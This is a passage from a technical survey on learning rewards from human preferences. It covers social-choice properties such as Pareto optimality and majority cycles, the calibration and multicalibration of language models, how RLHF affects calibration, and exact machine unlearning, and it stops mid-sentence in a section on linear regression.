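For degree $D$, their construction first places $D(D+1)+1$ responses in the plane. The scores a table would learn for them match $-x-y$, which is the only polynomial of degree $D$ or less that fits, up to a constant. They then add one more response, shifted very slightly from an existing one in the direction $(1,1)$. Every voter prefers the new response to the original, but $-x-y$ gives it a lower score, and the refitted polynomial stays close to $-x-y$. The construction uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

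Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. The networks use the ReLU activation function, $\max(0,x)$, and their parameters must stay within a suitable finite bound. This result covers only Pareto optimality. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

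These theorems are weak evidence about how often a large reward model reverses a unanimous preference. The number of responses in the network construction grows with the cube of the width. At width 100, it needs about 1.5 million responses and voters who have compared all of the more than a trillion pairs. Real preference datasets are usually small relative to the network. If a network can give every response in the data the same score a table would, and it reaches the minimum of the loss, then it respects unanimity on those responses for the same reason the table does.

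The reversed pairs in these constructions are also nearly identical, so reversing them does little harm in itself. The danger is that the reward can misrank new responses. In the linear example, the same wrong weights put $u$ well below $c$, and this mistake could not be detected from the training data. A network that fits its training data perfectly can make such mistakes too.

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating a few written principles as the voters, as in training methods that judge answers by a constitution. Unanimity is then more common than with hundreds of annotators, who seldom all agree. If the principles are helpfulness and low toxicity, for example, a violation means that a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

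### Choosing among the available rankings

Training on majority labels makes a table pass both tests, but Ge and colleagues prove that for a linear reward it restores only majority consistency, not Pareto optimality. No rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality if its output must be linear. When no linear reward can produce the majority ranking, the rule has to reverse some majority preferences. The majority's choices don't record which preferences were unanimous, so the rule may reverse a unanimous one.

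Ge and colleagues found that the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest votes, is also not Pareto optimal when the ranking must be linear. Without that restriction, it is Pareto optimal.

The paper's own method, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds the ranking from the top. For first place, it picks the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward can rank first while respecting every unanimous preference. It fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier choices fixed. The method satisfies both properties and is also monotone for the winner, meaning that if a voter moves the top-ranked response higher in their own ranking, that response stays on top.

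Each check is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Ranking $m$ responses takes on the order of $m^2$ checks, or up to about two million for 2,000 responses. The method also requires the majority's choice on every pair and whether it was unanimous, but preference datasets often contain only one judgment per pair. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from samples or from a linear model of each voter.

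The guarantee assumes that every voter's ranking is linear in the features. Otherwise, there may be no linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences, in which case the method cannot even choose a response to rank first. The final weights can score new responses, but the theorem covers only the responses that the method ranked.

### Spreading the comparisons evenly

Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training but change the data. They represent each comparison by the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. If these differences all have the same length and their directions are spread uniformly, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives a Pareto-optimal linear reward, provided that at least two voters have weights pointing in different directions.

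When the data are uniform, a voter's total loss depends only on the length of $\theta$ and the angle between $\theta$ and that voter's weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose all voters favor a change in direction $x$ but $\theta$ does not. Tilting $\theta$ towards $x$ while keeping its length can then reduce its angle to every voter's weights at once. This lowers every voter's loss, so $\theta$ was not the minimum.

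Unlike the guarantee for leximax Copeland, this one covers every pair of responses, including those outside the training data. It still requires voters with linear preferences and both conditions on the data, since uniform directions are not enough if the lengths depend on the direction. A developer can equalize the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Directions are harder to control, because language models produce some kinds of variation far more often than others, and the features may have hundreds of dimensions. The theorem assumes a continuous, perfectly uniform distribution, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would approximate it well enough.

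Majority consistency still fails on uniform data, though the paper questions whether it is desirable here. If 51% of voters have one set of weights and 49% have another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 51% completely. A small change in the electorate would then reverse the outcome, and a compromise between the two groups might be better.

### Slack for each response

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, let the reward deviate from the linear model by giving each response $c$ its own correction, or slack, $\varepsilon_c$:

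$$r(c) = \theta\cdot\varphi(c) + \varepsilon_c .$$

The slack added to each response's score resembles the private features that restore monotonicity. A linear program finds the weights and slacks that satisfy every unanimous and majority preference by at least a small margin $\eta$, while minimizing the total absolute slack. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break the cycle, but it never drops a unanimous preference. For responses with feature values 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 on the middle response give scores of 0, 2.001 and 2, so the middle response ranks first.

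The program always has a solution, assumes nothing about the voters, and is a single program, whereas leximax Copeland may need millions. But a new response has no slack, so the developer can score it only with the linear part, which may be poor. In one of the paper's examples, the weights that minimize slack reverse four of the six preferences, although other weights would reverse only two. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for preferences that the linear part does not satisfy by itself. In their experiments, this reduces the number of reversals but increases slack.

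The experiments used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. For each question, five people had ranked four AI-written statements. Each run used 100 or 500 questions and 768 features from a language model, which some runs compressed to fewer. The table covers the runs with 500 questions, or 2,000 statements. It compares the percentage of preferences reversed by the linear part, fitted with the second penalty and without any slack, with the percentage reversed by a linear Bradley–Terry model.

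| Features | All preferences, slack method | All preferences, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous, slack method | Unanimous, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48 | 25.71 | 9.26 | 8.34 |
| 250 | 20.60 | 23.91 | 8.04 | 6.29 |
| 500 | 13.31 | 20.50 | 5.07 | 3.34 |
| 768 | 1.39 | 17.51 | 0.44 | 2.24 |

With all 768 features, the slack method reversed 1.39% of the preferences and Bradley–Terry reversed 17.51%. The slack method took about 12 minutes, compared with 50 for Bradley–Terry. With fewer features, the gap was smaller, and Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences.

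The comparison favors the slack method in several ways. Nasipuri and colleagues tested the weights on the same statements they had used to fit them. The four statements for each question differ in at most three independent ways, or 1,500 across 500 questions, so 768 features leave a lot of room to fit the data closely. The experiment doesn't show how well the weights rank new statements, although ranking new statements is the reason for using a linear reward. The Bradley–Terry training also stopped after at most 100 iterations and may not have reached its minimum. The slack method also aims directly at majority preferences, whereas even a table fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss would reverse some of them. The rate for unanimous preferences is therefore the fairer comparison, and those results are mixed. With 500 questions, the slack method won only with all 768 features. With 100 questions,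 it won by about one percentage point or less at 25, 50 and 75 features and lost narrowly at 100.

### Estimating each person's preferences

The methods so far pool the votes before they learn a reward. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with separate linear weights for each person and takes their weighted average, which is again a linear reward on the same features. If every person's weights favor one response over another, so does any weighted average, whether or not the responses were in the data. In the earlier example, the average of $(1,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ is about $(0.33, 0.67)$. This gives $u$ a score of 1 and $c$ a score of 0, so $u$ ranks above $c$, as unanimity requires.

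The developer needs enough comparisons from each person to estimate that person's weights, and the argument depends on those estimates being accurate and on preferences being linear. Averaging also gives stronger preferences more influence. If the third voter's weights were $(-10,0)$, the average would rank $a$ last among $a$, $b$ and $c$, although two of the three voters rank it first. People therefore have a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that using one randomly chosen person's weights or taking a separate vote on each decision the system will face removes this incentive.

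### When the majority goes in circles

Some failures would remain even with perfect features. Suppose two thirds of the voters prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. To match these proportions, a Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of $\log 2$, about 0.69, in each comparison. But the gaps $r(a)-r(b)$, $r(b)-r(c)$ and $r(c)-r(a)$ add up to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three responses the same score, even if the model is a table with a separate score for each response.

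Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this source of error from the limits of the features. Let $\bar p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers one response to another, and let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that look the same to the model. The loss of a reward $r$ exceeds the lowest loss of any predictor, $L^*$, by exactly

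$$L(r)-L^{*} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r)\big),$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two rewards. The first term is the embedding loss, which arises when the features fail to distinguish responses that voters treat differently. The second is the agreement cost, the error that remains because a single score per response cannot reproduce the preferences visible through the features.

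They also prove a lower bound for rewards whose predicted probabilities are no more extreme than $\tilde p$ or $1-\tilde p$ on each pair. For any margin $\delta$ between 0 and ½,

$$L(r)-L^{*} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\big(\bar p-\tilde p\big)^2 \;+\; \frac12\left(\log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)^{2} C_\delta .$$

$C_\delta$ is the weighted probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least $\tfrac12+\delta$. In the three-response example, with features that distinguish all the responses and $\delta=1/6$, the bound is about 0.012 and the true excess loss is 0.038.

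Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, because they reveal cycles that coarser features hide. The excess of 0.038 is all embedding loss if the features cannot distinguish $a$, $b$ and $c$ at all, and all agreement cost if they distinguish all three.

In experiments on simulated preferences and on people's rankings of jokes and sushi, Dong and colleagues found that the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they argue against making features as rich as possible. However, if richer features keep every distinction that the coarser ones made, a sufficiently flexible reward can ignore the new distinctions, and the lowest achievable total cannot rise. Any increase must then come from how the rewards were fitted or from restrictions on them.

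The decomposition is more useful for diagnosing why a reward model fits the votes poorly. If the embedding loss is large, the developer can try better features. If the agreement cost is large because of majority cycles, better features will not help, and any scores the model learns will contradict some majority's preference.

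## Calibration: whether stated probabilities match outcomes

When majority preferences form a cycle and two thirds of voters agree on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry model gives each response a 50% chance of winning every comparison. If the two responses appear in random order, the first one wins half the time, so the predictions are right on average. They are still wrong for every pair, because one response wins two thirds of the time.

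A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases given probability $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out true. These predictions meet that standard, which shows that it is weak. A per-item learner with enough data meets a stronger one, because its probability is right for each item separately. A model with shared parameters can fail to be calibrated even on average.

### Counting outcomes for each item

Suppose an item has come up $n$ times and the outcome was positive $k$ times. If a table stores the probability $q$ for this item, its log loss is $-k\log q-(n-k)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q=k/n$. Squared loss is lowest at the same $q$. Both are proper losses, meaning that reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss, so a table trained with either one stores each item's observed frequency.

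Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, bound the error of such counts. Let $\pi_b$ be the true rate for item $b$, $\hat\pi_b$ the observed frequency, $N_b$ the number of observations and $\hat V_b$ the variance of the recorded outcomes. With $B$ items, the following holds for all of them at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$|\pi_b-\hat\pi_b| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}} + \frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}.$$

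With ten items and 1,000 observations of each, the error at 90% confidence is at most 7 percentage points for an item with a frequency near 50%, and at most 3 points for one near 1%. The bound assumes only that the observations are independent draws from one distribution.

A learner cannot estimate an item's probability from that item's past outcomes if it has never come up, and a language model rarely receives the same long prompt twice. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that confidence intervals for each item's probability cannot be precise if they have to be valid for every distribution. If every item appears only once, a learner cannot distinguish items that each have a 50% chance of being positive from items of which a random half are always positive and the rest never are. The learner therefore has to pool data from different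 items, and sharing parameters is one way to do this.

### One weight for two inputs

Consider a logistic model with one weight and no intercept, which gives input $x$ the probability $\sigma(\theta x)$. The inputs 1 and 2 are equally common, and their true rates are 0.8 and 0.5. With unlimited data, the log loss is lowest when

$$1\cdot\big(\sigma(\theta)-0.8\big)+2\cdot\big(\sigma(2\theta)-0.5\big)=0,$$

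which gives $\theta\approx 0.244$ and probabilities of 0.56 and 0.62. Of the cases given 56%, 80% turn out positive, and of the cases given 62%, only 50% do. The model is misspecified, since no weight produces both rates, and an error of 0.24 on input 1 cancels twice an error of 0.12 on input 2.

A developer can keep the weight fixed and use held-out labeled data to adjust the model's outputs. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the score $\theta x$ by a constant. In this model that only rescales the weight, which is already the best one, so the outputs don't change. The best adjustment that never reverses the order of the outputs gives both inputs 0.65. A lookup table that replaces 0.56 with 0.8 and 0.62 with 0.5 corrects both outputs.

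| Forecast | Input 1 | Input 2 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, with or without temperature scaling | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.675 |
| Best order-preserving adjustment | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.647 |
| Lookup table on the output | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.597 |

The lookup table works because the model gives the two inputs different outputs. If both outputs were 0.6, the table could only replace them with 0.65, which is calibrated but wrong for each input.

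Minimizing a proper loss can produce a badly calibrated model even when a calibrated one was available. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the positive and negative cases are spread evenly over two overlapping intervals. A logistic model could predict 0.5 everywhere and be perfectly calibrated, but minimizing the loss produces a sloping curve that has a lower loss and is badly calibrated.

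### When no simple adjustment would help

The same paper shows that calibration can survive parameter sharing because it requires much less than reaching the global minimum over all functions. If the cases given probability $v$ turn out positive with a different frequency $w$, then outputting $w$ in those cases lowers the loss. A model is therefore calibrated if no function of its output lowers the loss.

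To get a version that tolerates small errors, Błasiok and colleagues allow only smooth adjustments, which replace an output $v$ with $v+\eta(v)$, where $\eta$ never changes faster than $v$ does. Let the post-processing gap, pGap, be the largest reduction in squared loss that such an adjustment can achieve. The smooth calibration error is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\big],$$

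where $\eta$ is again smooth and takes values between −1 and 1. For every model and every distribution,

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2\;\le\;\mathrm{pGap}(f)\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

In the logistic example, the best smooth adjustment replaces both outputs with 0.65 and lowers the squared loss by 0.013. The smooth calibration error is about 0.063, so the theorem puts the gap between 0.004 and 0.127. This error is well below the average difference of 0.18 between the outputs and the true rates because it measures roughly how far the outputs have to move to become calibrated, and moving both to 0.65 changes them by only 0.06 on average.

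A deep network, unlike a logistic model, can implement a smooth adjustment to its predictions with a few extra layers. So if more layers and more training would no longer lower the loss, the network should be close to calibrated. This argument is informal for networks trained by gradient descent, but Błasiok and colleagues prove a version for training that penalizes complexity. If an adjustment adds at most 1 to a model's complexity and the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the smooth calibration error at the minimum of the penalized loss is at most $\sqrt\lambda$. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) derives a guarantee for the more common penalty on squared weights.

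To be well calibrated, a model needs low loss on new data. An earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small training sets perfectly, so their training loss was a poor predictor of their loss on new images, and they were poorly calibrated. Large language models see most of their training text about once, which keeps their training loss close to their loss on new text.

### Multicalibration

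Calibration errors on different groups can cancel. Suppose a model answers two equally common kinds of medical question, and is right 95% of the time on one and 65% on the other. If it always reports 80% confidence, it is calibrated overall, but its confidence is too high for patients with the second kind of question.

Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a chosen list. If the list contains only the group of all cases, this is ordinary calibration. If every item is a group of its own, it is the guarantee of a table. Between these extremes, the developer decides which distinctions matter. Formally, a model $f$ is multicalibrated with error $\gamma$ if

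$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\big]\,\big|\;\le\;\gamma$$

for every test function $c$ in a chosen class. A test function can pick out a group, a range of predictions, or both.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimizing loss can be enough to make a model multicalibrated. The test functions are all neural networks with $k$ nodes, and the model has the lowest squared loss of any network with $n$ nodes. For every $\alpha>0$, the model is multicalibrated with error $\sqrt\alpha$ for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$.

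If a test network detects a larger error, adding it to the model as a correction gives a larger network whose loss is more than $\alpha$ below the best loss at the original size. The squared loss lies between 0 and 1 and the best loss never rises with size, so this can happen at only a limited number of sizes. A small penalty on size removes these exceptions.

With $k=100$ and $\alpha=0.01$, at most 10,200 sizes are exceptions, or about 1% of the sizes up to a million nodes. But the error of 0.1 is an average over all cases. In a group that makes up 5% of the cases, the average error could be as high as $0.1/0.05=2$, which rules out nothing. Limiting the error within that group to 0.1 requires $\alpha=0.000025$, which allows about four million exceptions. The theorem also assumes that training finds nearly the best network of its size, and leaves open how much data that takes.

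*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how many examples the best possible method needs. Ordinary calibration with error $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples, since a method can estimate the overall average and always predict that. Multicalibration takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ if the list of groups may grow, even slowly, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For an error of 0.01, that is a million examples instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best earlier methods matched this rate, while the first multicalibration method, from 2018, needed about $\varepsilon^{-7}$.

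With a fixed list of groups, the rate stays at $\varepsilon^{-2}$, but the constant can be very large. The simple method is again a table, with a separate frequency for every combination of group memberships, and twenty overlapping groups can produce about a million combinations.

### From pretraining to human feedback

Pretraining minimizes the log loss on text, so the argument about simple adjustments applies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) work out one case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They multiply the probabilities of all texts the model rates above some threshold by $s$, then rescale all probabilities so the total stays one. At $s=1$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is the model's total probability for those texts minus their actual frequency. If the model family can make this adjustment and training has reached a minimum, the difference is zero.

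Users care more about an answer than its exact wording, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions with 70% confidence, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time. In over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models (pretrained only) were well calibrated when they answered directly. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

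Nakkiran and colleagues prove that semantic calibration is equivalent to a condition like the earlier one: no adjustment based on the model's confidence in its top answer would lower the loss. To make such an adjustment, a language model has to compute, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. They therefore expected calibration to fail when a model reasons step by step, because the answer then depends on reasoning it has not yet done. It did fail on mathematics problems, where base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was often right even when it had only a weak plurality.

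Reports that human feedback damages calibration date back to at least 2022. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that a model trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, although dividing its scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the effect widely known by showing that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but no longer did after reinforcement learning. However, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found no significant further loss of calibration when RLHF followed instruction tuning.

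### Shared parameters or the wrong objective

Damage to calibration that also occurs in a table, which shares no parameters across inputs, can't come from sharing. Suppose a model can't distinguish between questions in a group where answer A is right for 70% and B for 30%, and it gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose we then train it with the RLHF objective, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta=0.1$. The expected rewards of A and B differ by 0.4, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.4/0.1}\approx 55$ and gives A with 99.2% probability. The model now answers correctly 70% of the time instead of 58%, but its probabilities no longer match the outcomes. The same would happen in a table, because the objective rewards choosing the most likely answer and doesn't reward calibrated probabilities.

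The example also suggests why a single temperature can work. If A is right 60% or 90% of the time, the same training raises its probability to 91.7% or 99.996%, respectively. Dividing the scores by 5.7 brings the probabilities for the 60%, 70% and 90% cases to 60%, 70% and 86%. This works only if the reward tracks correctness. If annotators reward confident phrasing, no temperature corrects the resulting probabilities.

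Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model with 7 billion parameters. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with the log loss were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Because all three versions share parameters in the same way, this suggests that the training objective caused the difference. The failure with step-by-step reasoning seems to have a different cause, because it affected base models trained with a proper loss. In that case, calibration is limited by what the network can compute before it starts reasoning. Post-training can also affect how well a model generalizes. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the base version.

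### Calibrated models that say false things

Calibration does not make a model truthful. If a calibrated base model has no information about someone's birthday, it spreads its probability over all the dates, so a date drawn from that distribution is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so neither a table nor a network can infer the ones missing from its training data.

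The bound weakens as miscalibration grows, so a model can avoid it by outputting "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text. The model would then be miscalibrated as a model of text, but more useful.

Most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

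$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

Tests from 2026 in which models state their confidence as a number show large differences between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two models had better probability scores than its human tester. The best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident, so post-training evidently does not always leave a model overconfident. Newer models were not always better calibrated.

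A capable model can be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average forecast on the 87 valid problems was 61.7%, but in almost three weeks it solved nine, or 10.3%. The forecasts still contained information, since a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Selecting problems this way doesn't explain the gap, because a calibrated forecaster stays calibrated on cases chosen by its own forecasts, but it does leave forecasts below 50% untested.

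### Adjusting the outputs afterwards

Temperature scaling is the easiest way to correct miscalibration because it fits only one number and needs few held-out labels. It also never changes which answer ranks first. However, it can correct only one kind of error, and it did not reduce the error in the logistic example.

Binning is closer to a table. The developer sorts held-out cases by the model's output, divides them into bins of equal size, and replaces every output in a bin with the observed frequency there. The error bound for counting then applies to bins instead of items, for any model and distribution, but the outputs are coarser. With 10,000 held-out labels and ten bins, each output is within about 7 percentage points of the true rate with 90% confidence, even for frequencies near 50%. With 40 bins, the outputs distinguish more cases, but the bound grows to about 20 points.

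Gupta and colleagues prove that a guarantee of this kind requires discrete outputs. Temperature scaling and similar methods never map two different outputs to the same value, so a model with continuous outputs still has continuous outputs afterward. The same exact value then almost never occurs twice, and the problem of items seen only once returns. At 90% confidence, such a method cannot guarantee an error below 20 percentage points, however much data there is. This limit is for the worst distribution, and temperature scaling may work well on a particular one. The limit also concerns the true rate at each exact output. Smooth calibration error is less strict, and a developer can estimate it from a sample even when the outputs are continuous.

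Every adjustment of this kind can fail when the mix of inputs changes. In the logistic example, suppose input 2 becomes nine times as common as input 1. The forecast of 0.65 for both inputs is now too high, because the average rate has dropped to 0.53. The lookup table stays calibrated because it has a separate forecast for each input, 0.8 and 0.5, and the rate for each input has not changed.

If the developer knows how much more or less common each input has become, reweighting the held-out cases restores the guarantee for binning. The error bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest change in frequency. If some inputs become twice as common and others half as common, the bound is 16 times as large, and bringing it back to its original size takes 256 times as many labels. If the outcome rates for the same inputs change, only new labels help.

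### Rewarding honest probabilities

Another option is to change the objective. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer, and subtract a squared error, called the Brier score, from the usual reward. With $y=1$ for a correct answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is $y-(q-y)^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

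$$p-\big[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\big] \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is correct, and among honest reports it rises with $p$. The model therefore gains nothing by giving a worse answer whose correctness is easier to predict. A log loss penalty would create that incentive, because an honest 50% answer would have an expected reward of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would get 0.

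Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of these paragraphs. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten bins.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | Error, HotpotQA | Error, six other datasets | Tokens per answer, HotpotQA |
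|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.40 | – |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.24 | – |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| The same, without written analysis of uncertainty | 61.7 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |

After training for correctness alone, the model's calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers, 37%, so it must have claimed near certainty almost every time. Training with the Brier score nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA, but it lowered accuracy by about one point and made answers longer. The separate classifier reduced the error almost as much, but it requires a second large model.

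On the other datasets, the calibration error was still 0.21. The theorem assumes the model can set its confidence in each answer freely, as in a table. On unfamiliar questions, however, the confidence comes from parameters that training adjusted for HotpotQA, and a better objective can't fix that. In a version trained on mathematics, a short warm-up on worked examples of uncertainty improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

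The base model's error of 0.53 is compatible with the finding that base models are calibrated, because the two studies measured different things. A model's answers can be spread in the right proportions even when the confidence it states when asked is wrong. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) therefore trains the spread of the answers directly, by rewarding correct responses for agreeing with the model's other responses and wrong ones for disagreeing. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps stated confidence and the Brier score, but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

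### Matching the share of annotators

For a reward model, the probability may be the share of people who prefer one response to another. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward function with a weighted ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that favor the first response equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

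An ensemble of three equally weighted rewards can reproduce a majority cycle. If the rewards rank the responses $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$, the ensemble matches all three two-thirds majorities exactly. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 50% for each pair, which gives a mean squared error of 0.028.

Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rewards are enough for a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so they add rewards one at a time, training each on the errors that remain. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four rewards built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were better calibrated on new prompts than any single reward that always picks one side could be, and the gains tapered off at around six rewards. That baseline is weak, because even a reward that picks the majority's choice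 has a squared error of 0.09 on a pair that splits 70 to 30. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts probabilities, so it could do much better.

An ensemble needs several judgments of each pair, and the three datasets with human annotators averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 judgments per pair. Each reward also needs its own fine-tuning, and using the ensemble as intended requires training and storing a separate policy for each reward. The theorem on ensemble size assumes that some setting of the reward model's parameters can reproduce each annotator's preferences on all pairs. A table satisfies this assumption whenever each person's preferences form a ranking, but a reward model with shared parameters may not.

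## Exact unlearning: removing the influence of one training example

The table of counts that gives calibrated probabilities also makes data easy to delete. Suppose an item came up ten times and the outcome was positive seven times, so the table predicts 0.7. To delete one of the positive outcomes, a developer subtracts one from both counts, and the prediction becomes 6/9, or about 0.67. No other row changes, and the resulting table is identical to one built without that outcome.

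The developer has to keep the counts. A prediction of 0.7 could come from 7 positive outcomes out of 10 or 70 out of 100, and deleting one positive outcome gives 0.667 in the first case and 0.697 in the second.

Researchers call the removal of a training example's influence machine unlearning. Someone may request it under a privacy law such as the EU's GDPR, an annotator may want to withdraw feedback, or a developer may discover that an attacker planted false data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define the exact form by comparing two procedures. One trains on the dataset $D$ with algorithm $A$ and then applies an unlearning procedure $U$ to the example $z$. The other trains without $z$ from the start. Unlearning is exact if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

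$$P\big(U(A(D),\,D,\,z)\in S\big) \;=\; P\big(A(D\setminus\{z\})\in S\big).$$

The definition of exact unlearning compares distributions because training is random. Runs on different data can end with the same weights, so nobody can confirm a deletion by inspecting the weights. The evidence has to come from the procedure used to produce them. Model editing, by contrast, changes an answer without any guarantee about the influence of the training data behind it.

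Even in a table, removing the influence of one example may take more than subtraction. In the three-item table that illustrated monotonicity, suppose the first comparison favored $a$ over $b$ by a margin of 1 and the second rated $b$ and $c$ equal. The scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are then 0.375, −0.25 and −0.125. Deleting the first comparison returns all three scores to 0, including the score of $c$, which that comparison did not involve. The developer therefore has to refit the scores, but because the loss has only one minimum, refitting gives the same scores as retraining without the deleted comparison.

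### Models built from sums

Sharing parameters does not by itself rule out exact deletion. Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), showed that subtraction works for any model that depends on the data only through a fixed list of sums:

$$\text{model} = \mathrm{Learn}\Big(\sum_{z} g_1(z),\ \ldots,\ \sum_{z} g_m(z)\Big).$$

The developer stores the sums with the model. To delete an example, the developer subtracts its terms from the sums and reruns the last step. The updated sums match those from retraining without the example, so the resulting model is also the same, and the work does not grow with the size of the dataset.

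Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, has this form because its probabilities are ratios of counts. If 300 of 1,000 malicious programs contain some feature, deleting one of those 300 changes the feature's estimated probability from 300/1,000 to 299/999. Cao and Yang applied the method to a version of Zozzle, which uses naive Bayes to detect malicious JavaScript. Deletion took about a second, while retraining took over a day.

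Linear regression also qualifies, although every weight can affect every prediction. With a penalty of $\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, the weights that minimize half the sum of squared errors are

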